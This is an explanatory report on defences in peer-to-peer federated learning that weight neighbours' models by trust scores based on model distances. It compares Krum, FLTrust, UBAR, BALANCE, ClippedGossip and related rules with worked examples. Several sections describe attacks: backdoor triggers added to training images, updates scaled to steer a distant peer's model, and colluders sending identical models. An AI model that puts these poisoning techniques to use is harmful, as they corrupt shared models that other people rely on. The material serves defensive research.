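# Trust scores from model distances as a defence in peer-to-peer learning

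## How peers train a model together without a server

In peer-to-peer learning, several participants train a shared machine-learning model without a central server, and each keeps its data to itself. The participants, or peers, may be phones, hospitals, cars or data centres. Each peer trains a copy of the model on its own data, sends the trained copy to a few other peers, and blends the models it receives into its own. Researchers also call this decentralised federated learning or gossip learning. Peers send models directly to each other with no one checking them in between, so a malicious peer can send whatever it likes. In one family of defences, each peer measures how far a received model is from its own, or from the other models it received, and converts that distance into a trust score that determines how much weight the received model gets.

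A model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the data. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so two models of the same design have a distance between them, and a peer can average them number by number.

### With a server and without

The older arrangement is federated learning, which Google introduced in 2017 with its smartphone keyboard as the example. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) describes how each round works. A server sends the current model to some of the participants, who train it on their private data and return the results. The server then combines the returned models, by default averaging them, and all participants in the next round start from the combined model.

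If a central server crashes, training stops, and the server can become a bottleneck as more participants join. Participants must also trust its operator, who receives every individual model and could tamper with the shared one. Removing the server spreads the load across the network but, as Gabrielli and colleagues point out, also leaves peers responsible for their own security. Each peer can compare only the few models that reach it, whereas a server that averages everyone's models can compare them all.

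Some systems that run over the open internet give one central participant a special role. In *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models with outside contributors, only machines belonging to the organiser, Pluralis, average what the contributors send. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) uses "peer-to-peer" only for systems in which no participant has such a role, and this report does the same.

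True peer-to-peer training has recently been used for language models as well. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 134 million parameters on 2.7 billion tokens of text, using 32 copies that swapped parameters with changing sets of partners. Most experiments on trust scores are much smaller, with a few dozen peers and image datasets such as MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

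### One training round

In the communication graph, each node is a peer, and a link joins any two peers that exchange models directly. Peers that share a link are neighbours. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides each round into two steps.

In the first step, a peer trains on its own data. It draws a small random batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest) and moves its parameters a short way in the opposite direction. It may do this once or many times. It then sends the resulting local model to all its neighbours while receiving theirs.

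In the second step it mixes:

new model = α · own local model + (1 − α) · aggregate of the neighbours' local models

The self-weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a peer relies on its own model. In plain averaging, the aggregate is the mean of the neighbours' models. With α = 0.5 and ten neighbours, each neighbour's model therefore makes up 5 per cent of the result. The defences in this field mostly keep the formula but replace the plain mean with a more selective aggregate.

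At α = 1 a peer ignores its neighbours, so malicious ones cannot harm it, but it also learns nothing from the honest ones. Fang and colleagues measured the benefit of sharing models on MNIST, with 20 peers that each had ten neighbours. When the peers trained alone, the worst of them misclassified 29 per cent of test digits. With plain averaging and no attackers, this fell to 10 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the same training with a server. A defence has to preserve that gain, because a rule that rejects every neighbour leaves each peer training alone.

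The gain is large partly because the peers' data differed so much. About 80 per cent of each peer's examples were of a single digit. Data whose distribution varies from peer to peer is called heterogeneous, or non-IID. Such data makes cooperation worthwhile, but it also makes honest models harder to recognise.

### Gossip averaging

No peer ever hears from the whole network, yet information does travel through it. The mechanism is gossip averaging, in which every node repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, write it as

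xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j. If each node's weights add up to 1, any two neighbours weight each other equally, and the graph is connected, then all nodes converge to the average of the starting values.

For example, four peers in a ring could each update their value by giving a third of the weight to their own value and a third to each neighbour's. If one starts at 12 and the others at 0, the true average is 3. After one round the values are 4, 4, 0 and 4. After two they are 4, 2.67, 2.67 and 2.67, and after three every peer is within 0.34 of the average, even though opposite peers never exchange messages.

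The spectral gap γ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how quickly averaging brings the peers into agreement. Their disagreement is the distance between the list of their values and the list in which every peer holds the average. Each round of averaging shrinks this distance to at most 1 − γ times what it was. In the ring, γ is 2/3, so the disagreement falls to a third each round. A disconnected graph has γ = 0, because values never pass between its separate parts.

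In *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives*, Colin, Bellet and colleagues (2026) describe a variant, introduced by Boyd and others in 2006, in which nodes wake at random times and average with one random neighbour. They report that it also converges exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the spectral gap. Fast averaging does not guarantee good learning, however. Cagnasso and colleagues cite earlier work in which the spectral gap did not predict how well peers learned from identically distributed data.

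In each round, local training moves the peers' models apart and mixing brings them closer together, so honest peers hold different models for much of the process. Peers also influence one another unequally. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) follow an update from one end of a chain of five peers to the other, where each peer averages its own model equally with those of its neighbours. Each of the three middle peers reduces the update to a third of its strength and the last peer halves it, which leaves 1/54 of the original.

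### Byzantine peers and their aims

A Byzantine peer is one that may deviate from the procedure in any way. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, a puzzle in distributed computing about reaching agreement when some parties lie. He and colleagues assume that such peers can send arbitrary messages, send different ones to different neighbours, collude, and know the data and models of every honest peer, but cannot access an honest peer's machine or tamper with messages between two honest peers. The definition also covers accidents, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, mention stalled processes and biased data samples as possible causes.

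Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Fang and colleagues assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the whole communication graph and every peer's settings. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on peer-to-peer learning, assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule but not the graph.

An attacker may want to make honest peers' models get many inputs wrong, and the crudest way is to send random noise. Or it may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. In a traffic-sign example from Bouchiha and colleagues, the malicious peer adds a small pattern to some of its training images (a quarter of them in their experiments), relabels those images as the class it wants, and trains on the altered and unaltered images together.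 A model that absorbs the backdoor still classifies ordinary signs correctly but assigns signs with the pattern to the attacker's class.

Peers can also spy on one another. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed training images from the models that a neighbour sent out. Trust scores don't prevent this, because they only control what a peer accepts from others.

Each aim has its own measure.

- **Worst test error among honest peers.** Test every honest peer's final model on clean data and report the highest error rate.
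- **Attack success rate.** Give the final models test inputs that carry the trigger and count the share that they classify as the attacker wants. Fang and colleagues and Bouchiha and colleagues both report the highest rate among honest peers.

Fang and colleagues measure a defence by the error of the worst peer, because a low average can hide a few peers with ruined models. They don't judge it by how closely the honest peers agree, since peers can agree on a bad model. Even the worst peer's error can miss a backdoor attack. When Fang and colleagues ran one on MNIST against FLTrust, a defence first designed for servers, the worst error stayed at 0.10, the same as without an attack, while the attack success rate reached 0.73.

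### How one peer steers plain averaging

Plain averaging has no defence against a single bad participant, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a server averages four numbers, and three honest workers send 1, 2 and 3. A fourth who wants the average to be 100 sends 394. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for any fixed weighted sum of vectors. If the combination is Σ λᵢVᵢ and the attacker, worker n, wants the outcome U, it sends

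Vₙ = (U − the weighted sum of everyone else's vectors) / λₙ

and U is what comes out. Careful choice of the weights does not help as long as the attacker's weight is above zero. The server could set that weight to zero, Blanchard and colleagues note, but then it must know which worker is the bad one.

In a peer-to-peer network, the attacker reaches only its neighbours directly, and its influence fades with every link, as in the chain of five. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the defence UBAR, proves that distance in the graph does not protect the other peers. The influence fades by a known factor, so the attacker can scale up what it sends in advance to compensate.

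Their theorem concerns peers that average their own model equally with those of their neighbours, so that a peer with k neighbours gives each model a weight of 1/(k + 1). The attacker wants to add some vector v to the model of a target several links away. It takes the model it would honestly have sent and adds

v · (k₁ + 1) · (k₂ + 1) · … · (k_τ + 1)

where k₁ to k_τ are the neighbour counts of the peers along the shortest path, with the target last. After as many rounds as there are links, the target's model has moved by exactly v.

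Suppose the target is two links from the attacker, and both the target and the peer in between have four neighbours. The factor is then 5 × 5 = 25. In the first round, the attacker sends its honest model plus 25v. The peer in between gives that message a weight of one fifth, so its own model moves by 5v. In the second round, it unknowingly passes on the altered model, which the target also weights by one fifth, so the target's model moves by v. For the chain of five peers, the same calculation gives a factor of 54, the inverse of the dilution that Pasquini and colleagues computed.

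Guo and colleagues assume that only one path of that length joins the attacker and the target. If there are several, their contributions add up, so the attacker can send a smaller message. The result is exact because, in their version of the round, each peer computes its gradient before the altered model reaches it. In the train-then-mix round described earlier, the peer in between trains on its shifted model before passing it on, which changes the shift somewhat. To be precise, the attacker also needs the neighbour counts along the path, which it doesn't have without the graph. It doesn't need this precision if it only wants to wreck the target's accuracy.

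The attack also moved the peer in between, five times as far as the target, and every other neighbour that received the message. A higher self-weight does not prevent any of this. With α = 0.5 and four neighbours, each neighbour's model has a weight of one eighth, so the attacker needs a factor of 8 per link, or 64 for two links.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of such messages by making 4 of the 20 MNIST peers malicious while keeping plain averaging. Random noise raised the worst error from 0.10 to 0.90, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The backdoor attack also produced an error of 0.90, with an attack success rate of 1.00. A model that answered every image with the attacker's digit would get about the same scores, so the attack ruined the model's accuracy rather than leaving a hidden backdoor. When the malicious peers trained on data with false labels and sent the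 results unaltered, the error stayed at 0.10. Averaging can therefore tolerate some bad models, but it doesn't limit how far a single message can move the result.

In the two-link example, the attacker's message is 25 times as far from an honest model as the distance it shifts the target's model, which suggests that a receiving peer might be able to detect it. However, the peer has only its own data, its own model and the model that each neighbour sends per round as a list of numbers. It cannot see its neighbours' data or check that they trained on real data at all, and it does not know how many of them are malicious.

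## How distances between models become trust scores

A trust score turns a received model's distance into a mixing weight. If sⱼ is the score of the model wⱼ from neighbour j, and no score is negative, the peer replaces the plain mean in its mixing step with

aggregate = Σⱼ sⱼwⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

Neighbour j's model then makes up (1 − α) · sⱼ / Σₖ sₖ of the new model. Equal scores give plain averaging, and a score of zero excludes a model. If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the peer can only keep its own model for that round. Some rules also change a received model before averaging it, for example by scaling it down.

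The proof that one attacker can steer any fixed weighted sum no longer applies, because the weights depend on what the neighbours send. An attacker's message that lies 25 times too far out may receive no weight.

### The choices behind a score

An example with two-parameter models shows how the choices matter. Suppose a peer has trained its local model to O = (10, 0) and receives five others. A and B come from honest neighbours with similar data, and D comes from an honest neighbour with unusual data. Two colluding attackers both send M. Plain averaging of the five received models would give the attackers 40 per cent of the weight.

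| Model | Parameters | Distance from O | Cosine similarity to O | Length relative to O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (10, 1) | 1.00 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| B (honest) | (11, 0) | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.10 |
| D (honest, unusual data) | (10, 5) | 5.00 | 0.894 | 1.12 |
| M (two colluders) | (12, 2) | 2.83 | 0.986 | 1.22 |

A designer first has to decide what to compare. Whole models reflect all the training so far. Updates, the changes a peer's local training makes to its model, isolate the latest round, but two updates are comparable only if both peers started from much the same model. A server ensures this by sending every peer the same model, whereas peers without a server start each round from different ones. A rule can also compare only a few layers, which takes less computation. *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) compares only the final layers of an image classifier,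 on the grounds that these affect its decisions most and are the most likely target. If peers then mix whole models, such a rule leaves the other layers unchecked.

The next choice is how to measure the difference between models. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, and it grows when two models differ in direction or in length. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, and it ignores length. An attacker could multiply an honest model by 100 without changing its cosine similarity to any other model, so rules that use cosine usually rescale the models as well. A norm ratio compares only the lengths, so it would reveal the attacker's scaling but not a change of direction. In the table, the honest model D is the outlier by Euclidean distance and cosine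 similarity, while M is the outlier by length.

A peer also has to choose what to measure distances from. It can use its own model, which is the only one it knows to be honest but reflects only one peer's data. Or it can compare the received models with one another, which draws on more evidence, though some of it may come from attackers. This also takes more computation. With ten neighbours, a peer computes 10 distances from its own model but 45 between all pairs of received models. Peers can also delegate the work to a small group. In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), the peers pick a random committee, which computes a single robust aggregate for everyone under encryption, so that no member can see the individual updates or alter the result alone. This protects privacy better than sending models openly, but it needs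 an honest majority on the committee, and every peer receives the same model.

The last choice is how to turn distances into weights. A peer can accept or reject each model, as in BALANCE, the defence that Fang and colleagues propose. It can also rank the models and keep the best few, clip them by pulling distant ones closer before averaging, or give them graded weights. In the example, accepting only models within a distance of 2 from O leaves A and B and gives an aggregate of (10.5, 0.5). Weighting every model by one over its distance gives the two colluders 24 per cent of the weight between them and D 7 per cent. The graded rule therefore keeps some of D's contribution, but it also includes the colluders' models.

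### Three premises

Whatever the choices, the argument for trusting nearby models rests on three premises.

1. Honest models resemble one another.
2. Enough honest influence reaches each peer.
3. Harmful models look different.

If the first and third assumptions hold, some boundary separates the honest models from the harmful ones, and a peer can find it without seeing anyone's data. The second ensures that some honest models are worth accepting, so information still spreads through the network. Together, the three imply that a peer can keep most of the benefit of sharing models while limiting the damage an attacker can do. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025), a study of defences for servers, describes the first and third as the common assumption behind many robust averaging methods.

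If the first premise is false, a peer rejects honest neighbours such as D and misses out on unusual data that it lacks. If the second is false, the peer either ends up training alone or judges what is normal by the attackers' models. If the third is false, it accepts a harmful model at full weight.

The first and third premises also depend on each other, because a harmful model stands out less when the honest models differ more from one another. Ergisi and colleagues show this with ten clients that trained on very uneven shares of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Three malicious clients used an obvious attack, reversing the sign of their gradients, but one malicious gradient was still closer to an honest client's gradient than another honest client's gradient was.

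### Krum

The best-known rule that compares received models with one another is Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues designed for a server that collects gradients from workers. They start from a simpler rule that picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one attacker but not against two. Suppose five honest workers send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One attacker sends 135, which is too far from the others to be picked but raises the average of all seven values. The other sends 25, which is exactly that average. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 25.

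Krum prevents this by ignoring the distances to the farthest vectors. Let n be the number of vectors and f the number of Byzantine ones that the rule should tolerate. The score of vector i is

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 vectors closest to Vᵢ

and the server uses the vector with the lowest score. Unlike the trust scores above, a low Krum score is good: the winner gets a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. In the example with seven numbers and f = 2, each score covers the three nearest values. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 all score 6, while 25 scores 1,325.

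The rule needs n to be at least 2f + 3 so that the winner's nearest vectors include at least one honest one. Up to f of its n − f − 2 nearest vectors may be Byzantine, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones, and this number must be at least 1. The proof also has to show that the winner's score is small. Each honest vector's score leaves out f + 1 other vectors, and at least one of these must be honest because at most f vectors are Byzantine. Any Byzantine vector counted in an honest vector's score is therefore no farther away than some honest vector. This means that distances between honest vectors limit the honest scores, and the winner's score is no worse than those, even if the winner is Byzantine.

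This limits how far the winner can be from the true gradient, but the limit is loose. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, which is the first premise in its strongest form. They also require the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one to be less than the length of the true gradient divided by a factor

η = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

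With n = 5 and f = 1, η is 4.2. With n = 20 and f = 4, it is 9.5, so the noise has to stay below about a tenth of the gradient. Workers can reduce the noise by using larger batches. But gradients shrink as training approaches a good solution, so the condition eventually fails. Under some further conditions on the error function, the proof guarantees that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise. Attackers can still bias the choice within that region.

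Fang and colleagues use Krum without a server by having each peer apply it to the models from its neighbours, with f set to the number of malicious models among them. The peer then mixes the model Krum selects with its own. In practice, a peer doesn't know f and has to assume a value. With five received models, f can be at most 1, and each score then uses the distances to the two nearest models.

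| Model | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score | Score with O included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 2, 5 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 13, 13 | 26 | 42 |
| M (each copy) | 0, 5 | 5 | 10 |
| O | – | – | 10 |

Krum picks a colluder because the two copies of M are at distance zero from each other, so half the distances in each copy's score are zero. This doesn't contradict Krum's proof, which covers only one attacker among five models. The example has two attackers, which would require at least seven models.

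If the peer adds its own model to the comparison, there are six models and each score covers the three nearest. A and B now have the best scores, with 8 against 10 for M, because O lies close to both. Six models are still too few to guarantee protection against two attackers, and the outcome depends on where the models lie.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different Krum, which leaves out the f farthest vectors instead of f + 1, and proves a bound for any f below n/2. The squared distance between the chosen vector and the honest average is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared distance of the honest vectors from that average. The guarantee now covers five models with two attackers. In the example, this version also picks M, with the same scores as before, but the bound holds easily. The average of the honest models A, B and D is (10.33, 2), and M is 1.67 from it,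 closer than the honest B at 2.11. A guarantee of this kind limits how far the chosen model can be from the honest ones, but it doesn't establish whether a model that close can do harm, which is a matter for the third premise.

### Keeping more than one model

Krum discards all models but one, which wastes most of what honest neighbours have learned. Multi-Krum averages m models instead. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, Krum selects one vector, removes it, and runs again on the rest until it has selected m vectors. They prove this is safe for large enough n, provided that n − m is greater than 2f + 2. With 20 vectors and f = 4, m can be at most 9. A faster version computes the scores once and selects the m vectors with the lowest scores. *ByzSecAgg* (2023), a scheme for robust averaging on encrypted updates, defines Multi-Krum this way. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this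 faster version is safe.

The two versions can give different results when attackers collude. Take m = 2 and f = 1 in the example, though five models are too few for the guarantee. The shortcut averages the two models with the lowest scores, which are the two copies of M, so the colluders control the whole aggregate. The repeated version also picks a copy of M first, but the remaining copy then has no identical model left to match. Its score, which now covers only the nearest model, is 5, against 2 for A and B, so the second model picked is honest.

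Ergisi and colleagues treat such closeness as a warning sign in itself. Their rule, PRODIGY, multiplies two scores for each gradient. The proximity score is higher for gradients that lie near others, ignoring the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest. The dissimilarity score measures how much a gradient and its f − 1 nearest neighbours vary, relative to the length of their average, and is zero if they are identical. The server drops the f gradients with the lowest products and weights the rest by their products.

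With f = 2, PRODIGY scores both copies of M in the example at zero and gives A, B and D 35, 35 and 31 per cent of the weight. No other rule in this section does as well on these six models. But this result depends on the colluders sending identical copies. If one of them sends (12, 1) instead, PRODIGY drops the other colluder and the honest D, and gives (12, 1) about 30 per cent of the weight.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments with ten clients and very uneven data, PRODIGY did far better than its rivals against colluders who send nearly the same small deviation from the honest average. In one setting its accuracy was 56 per cent, while a strengthened Krum fell to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. PRODIGY had more difficulty with reversed gradients. Under that attack, in another setting where each client sent a running average of its gradients, plain averaging with no defence reached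 64 per cent, PRODIGY 47 and the strengthened Krum 40. Ergisi and colleagues suggest that the defences sometimes treated malicious gradients as honest, whereas the plain average reflected the honest majority.

### Clusters of models

Another way to use the received models is to sort them into groups. SwarmShield does this in four steps.

1. Each peer extracts the parameters of the chosen layers as one long vector.
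2. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data along the directions in which they vary most, shortens the vectors.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the shortened vectors into clusters, each with a centre that is the average of its members.
4. Each peer gets a score for the round of 1 minus its distance from the main cluster's centre, divided by the largest such distance.

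SwarmShield blends this score with the peer's earlier ones and deducts a penalty if the vector does not match a fingerprint the peer published in advance. It then excludes peers whose trust is more than β standard deviations below the mean and weights the rest by their trust.

Because the score is relative, the most distant peer always gets 0, even if every peer is honest and the distances are tiny. The cut-off is relative too. Among three peers, the lowest score can be at most about 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule excludes nobody if β is above that value. Justine and colleagues tested SwarmShield on three machines, one of them malicious, so this limit applies to their test. The peers elect a leader for each round, and the leader computes every score and merges the models.

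SwarmShield's reported gains are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 59 per cent without any attack. Four kinds of attack did almost no damage even with no defence, leaving accuracy at 57 to 59 per cent. With SwarmShield, accuracy under attack was 71 per cent. Blocking an attack can't by itself raise accuracy above the attack-free level, so something else must account for most of the gain.

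DFL-Dual, by contrast, leaves the judgement to each peer. In *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that Euclidean distance alone cannot separate poisoned from honest models when there are very many parameters. They add a second distance, between the data the models seem to have been trained on. To estimate a neighbour's data, the receiving peer starts with random images with fixed labels and adjusts the images until training on them would change the model in the same direction as the neighbour's last update. The resulting images look like noise, but Sun and colleagues report that the images' distribution resembles that of the real data. The calculation needs the model the neighbour started the round with, which the receiving peer does not normally see. It also needs training settings that the neighbour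 itself reports.

The peer compares two such synthetic datasets by their Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. It adds the Euclidean distance between the models, multiplied by a constant, and caps the sum. Clustering then has two stages.

In the first stage of DFL-Dual, the peer takes each model in turn, including its own, and splits the other models into two groups by their combined distance from that model. It keeps the group with the higher average cosine similarity to its own model. The divergence rate of the model being considered is its total distance to the kept group, divided by the same total for the peer's own model. In the second stage, the peer splits all the models into two groups by divergence rate, again keeps the group with the higher average cosine similarity to its own model, and averages the models in that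 group.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on networks of ten peers. On MNIST, the attack success rate of a scaled-up backdoor was 0.5 per cent, and it stayed low even when eight of the ten peers were malicious, as long as the two honest peers were linked. Both distances were necessary. Without the data distance, a backdoor that shifts the model only slightly succeeded 96 per cent of the time on MNIST, compared with 0.6 per cent under the full method.

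The six-model example shows one way this can happen. With Euclidean distances alone and no caps, the procedure keeps O and both copies of M, and drops A, B and D. The two copies of M are at distance zero from each other, which gives them the lowest divergence rates. D lowers the average cosine similarity of whichever group it is in, so the group with the colluders looks more trustworthy. The full method has a chance of avoiding this only if the colluders' synthetic data look wrong.

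### FLTrust and a reference of one's own

Rules that compare received models with one another have no fixed point to measure from, and enough colluders can always shift the picture. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server such a fixed point. The server collects a small clean dataset, of around 100 examples, and in every round trains the shared model on it just as the clients train on theirs. Call the server's update g₀ and client j's update gⱼ. The trust score is

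sⱼ = max(0, cos(gⱼ, g₀))

so an update that points away from the server's counts for nothing. The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them with the scores as weights. Rescaling stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending a huge update. It also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues defend on the grounds that short ones are more likely to be honest. The server's own update serves only as a yardstick and does not enter the average, because it comes from so few examples.

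On MNIST, FLTrust kept the error at 0.04 when 60 per cent of clients were malicious and knew the rule. Plain averaging had the same error without an attack. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the final error that holds for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the server's and clients' data come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the method worked only if the server's data did not differ too much from the clients'.

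A peer has no clean dataset from a central organiser, but it can trust that no neighbour has tampered with its own training data. Using the peer's model as the reference in place of the server's changes the method in several ways. The reference reflects one peer's data, which may be lopsided, so a neighbour may score low only because it trained on different examples. The reference also becomes part of the result, because the peer mixes in its own model with weight α. Because peers have no common starting point, Fang and colleagues compare whole models rather than updates when they adapt FLTrust. They also drop the graded weights. Each peer takes the models whose cosine similarity to its own is positive, rescales them to the length of its own model, and averages them equally.

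The switch to whole models does the most harm. Models that have trained together for a while have much in common, and this shared part dominates the cosine similarity. In the example, the similarities to O are 0.995 for A, 1 for B, 0.894 for D and 0.986 for M. All are positive, so the adapted rule accepts every model and the colluders keep their 40 per cent. A stricter cut-off would not help much, because it would reject D first, and M's similarity is less than 0.01 below A's.

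Comparing updates spreads the scores out but may not put them in the right order. If all six models had started the round at (9, 0), the cosine similarities of the updates would be 0.71 for A, 1 for B, 0.20 for D and 0.83 for M. With FLTrust's original weights, the colluders would together get 47 per cent of the total weight, more than under plain averaging.

Sun and colleagues compared DFL-Dual with several methods, including their own adaptation of FLTrust. On MNIST, under three attacks meant to ruin accuracy, their adaptation reached 18, 20 and 10 per cent accuracy, while plain averaging reached 26, 71 and 26 per cent. These figures come from the designers of a competing method, but they are consistent with the test by Fang and colleagues, in which adapted FLTrust failed to stop a backdoor attack.

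Euclidean distance from O separates the models in the example better than cosine does. A and B are at distance 1 and M is at 2.83, so a peer that accepts everything within a distance of 2 rejects both colluders. But the honest D is at 5, and any radius large enough to include D also includes M.

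## Scores measured from a peer's own model

A peer that measures distances from its own model must decide which distances are too large without knowing which neighbours are honest. A peer using UBAR keeps a fixed share of its neighbours, choosing those with the nearest models. A peer using BALANCE accepts every model within a radius that shrinks during training. In ClippedGossip, the peer accepts every model but pulls distant ones closer to its own. In remove-then-clip, it discards the farthest models before pulling the rest closer.

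### Why the peer's own model

Guo and colleagues chose the peer's own model for UBAR because attackers can shift the mean or median of the received models but can't overwrite the peer's own. Colluders also gain nothing by sending similar models. Krum selected M partly because its two copies were close to each other, but each copy is 2.83 from O however many copies there are.

Measuring distances only from a peer's own model also takes little computing time. Guo and colleagues timed one round of aggregation in a network of 30 peers training on CIFAR-10. Their peer-to-peer version of Krum took 4.36 seconds, while UBAR took 0.55 seconds even though it also tests some of the models on data. Plain averaging took 0.05 seconds.

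Byzantine peers can still influence the reference, because a peer's model contains whatever the peer accepted in earlier rounds. If a malicious model passes the test in one round, it shifts the point from which the peer measures in the next. Guo and colleagues argue that Byzantine peers can never manipulate a reference trained on local data, but this is true only of the data itself.

### UBAR's first stage

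In UBAR, each peer assumes that a certain share of its neighbours is honest. The first stage has three steps.

1. Compute the Euclidean distance from the peer's own model to each received model.
2. Rank the neighbours by this distance.
3. Keep the nearest ones, up to the assumed share, and drop the rest.

A second stage tests the surviving models on some of the peer's own training data. Guo and colleagues added it because sophisticated attacks can get past the first.

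In the six-model example, three of the five neighbours are honest, so the correct share is 60 per cent. If the peer assumes this share, it keeps A, B and one copy of M, and drops the other copy and the honest D. If it assumes a more cautious 40 per cent, it keeps only A and B, which excludes both copies of M but still leaves out D.

The first stage has no fixed threshold for closeness. A peer that assumes 60 per cent of its neighbours are honest keeps the closest three of five, however far away the third is, and drops the other two even if all five are honest and nearly identical. The peer also has to assume this share because it can't observe the true one. Guo and colleagues suggest that peers assess the threat before training, or assume a single honest neighbour if they know nothing about it. In their experiments, they set the assumed share to 40 per cent for every peer and kept the true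 share above that.

### BALANCE's shrinking radius

Fang and colleagues designed BALANCE so that a peer doesn't need to know how many of its neighbours are malicious. Peer i accepts the model wⱼ from neighbour j if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ r, where r = g · exp(−κλ(t)) · ‖wᵢ‖

Here ‖wᵢ‖ is the norm, or length, of the peer's own local model, and r is the acceptance radius. The acceptance factor g sets the starting radius as a share of that norm. The function λ(t) grows with the round number t, and κ controls how fast the radius shrinks. By default, Fang and colleagues use g = 0.3, κ = 1 and λ(t) = t/T, where T is the total number of rounds. The radius then starts at 30 per cent of the model's norm and ends at 11 per cent. The peer averages the models it accepts with equal weights and mixes the result with its own model as usual.

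A single distance test limits both the direction and the length of an accepted model. At the starting radius, an accepted model has 70 to 130 per cent of the length of the peer's own model and differs from it in direction by at most 17.5 degrees. Fang and colleagues shrink the radius during training because they expect honest models to come closer together as training converges.

In the example, O has norm 10, so the radius starts at 3. The peer accepts A, B and both copies of M, and rejects the honest D. The accepted models average (11.25, 1.25), and with α = 0.5 the peer moves from (10, 0) to (10.625, 0.625). The colluders make up 25 per cent of the new model, compared with 20 per cent under plain averaging, because the peer divides D's weight among the models it accepted. If the peer met the same models in the last round, its radius would be 1.10 and it would accept only A and B.

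But the peer may no longer be at O by then. After the first round, M is only 1.94 away from it, compared with 2.83 before. If nobody trains any further and every neighbour keeps sending the same model, the peer settles at (11.25, 1.25), where M is 1.06 away and A and B are each 1.27 away. In the last 2 per cent of rounds the radius falls below 1.27, so the peer rejects its two honest neighbours and moves to M. Real peers keep training, which pulls each of them back towards its own data, but the example shows how a shrinking radius can favour an attacker that was accepted early.

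The radius also depends on the norm of the model, which has no fixed relation to how much honest models differ. Suppose every model in the example had a third parameter equal to 100. All distances would stay the same, but O's norm would rise to about 100.5 and the starting radius to 30, so the peer would accept everything. A value of g that works for one model design may therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

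### ClippedGossip

Instead of choosing between accepting and rejecting a model, a peer can limit how far any model moves it. He and colleagues do this in ClippedGossip, which they originally called self-centered clipping. The peer computes

new model = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · ( wᵢ + clip(wⱼ − wᵢ, τ) ), where clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

The sum includes the peer itself, and Wᵢⱼ are the fixed mixing weights of gossip averaging. If wⱼ lies within the clipping radius τ of the peer's model, the peer uses it unchanged. If wⱼ lies farther away, the peer replaces it with the point at distance τ from its own model on the straight line towards wⱼ.

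Pulling a model in this way is the same as giving it a trust score of

sⱼ = min(1, τ / distance)

and giving the rest of its weight to the peer's own model. ClippedGossip therefore differs from BALANCE in where the lost weight goes. Under BALANCE, the remaining neighbours share the weight of a rejected model, whereas under ClippedGossip it returns to the peer.

With τ = 1, the scores in the example are 1 for A and B, 0.2 for D and 0.35 for each copy of M. If α = 0.5, each neighbour has a fixed weight of 0.1, so the new model is (10.24, 0.34). Together, the colluders move the peer by 0.2. This is the farthest they can move it, even with more extreme models, because their combined effect is limited to their total mixing weight multiplied by τ.

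Choosing τ involves a trade-off. A small radius restrains attackers, but it also discards more of what honest neighbours have learned. For the proof, He and colleagues bound both errors. The attackers can push the peer by at most δτ, where δ is the Byzantine weight, the total mixing weight of the peer's malicious neighbours. Clipping honest models costs at most S/τ, where S is the weighted sum of the squared distances to the honest neighbours. The two bounds are equal at

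τ = √(S/δ)

and this is the radius the proof uses. In the example, S = 0.1 · (1 + 1 + 25) = 2.7 and δ = 0.2, so τ is 3.67. At this radius the peer clips only the honest D, and both copies of M count in full. That is compatible with the proof, which limits the damage in the worst case and doesn't promise to reduce the influence of a particular attacker.

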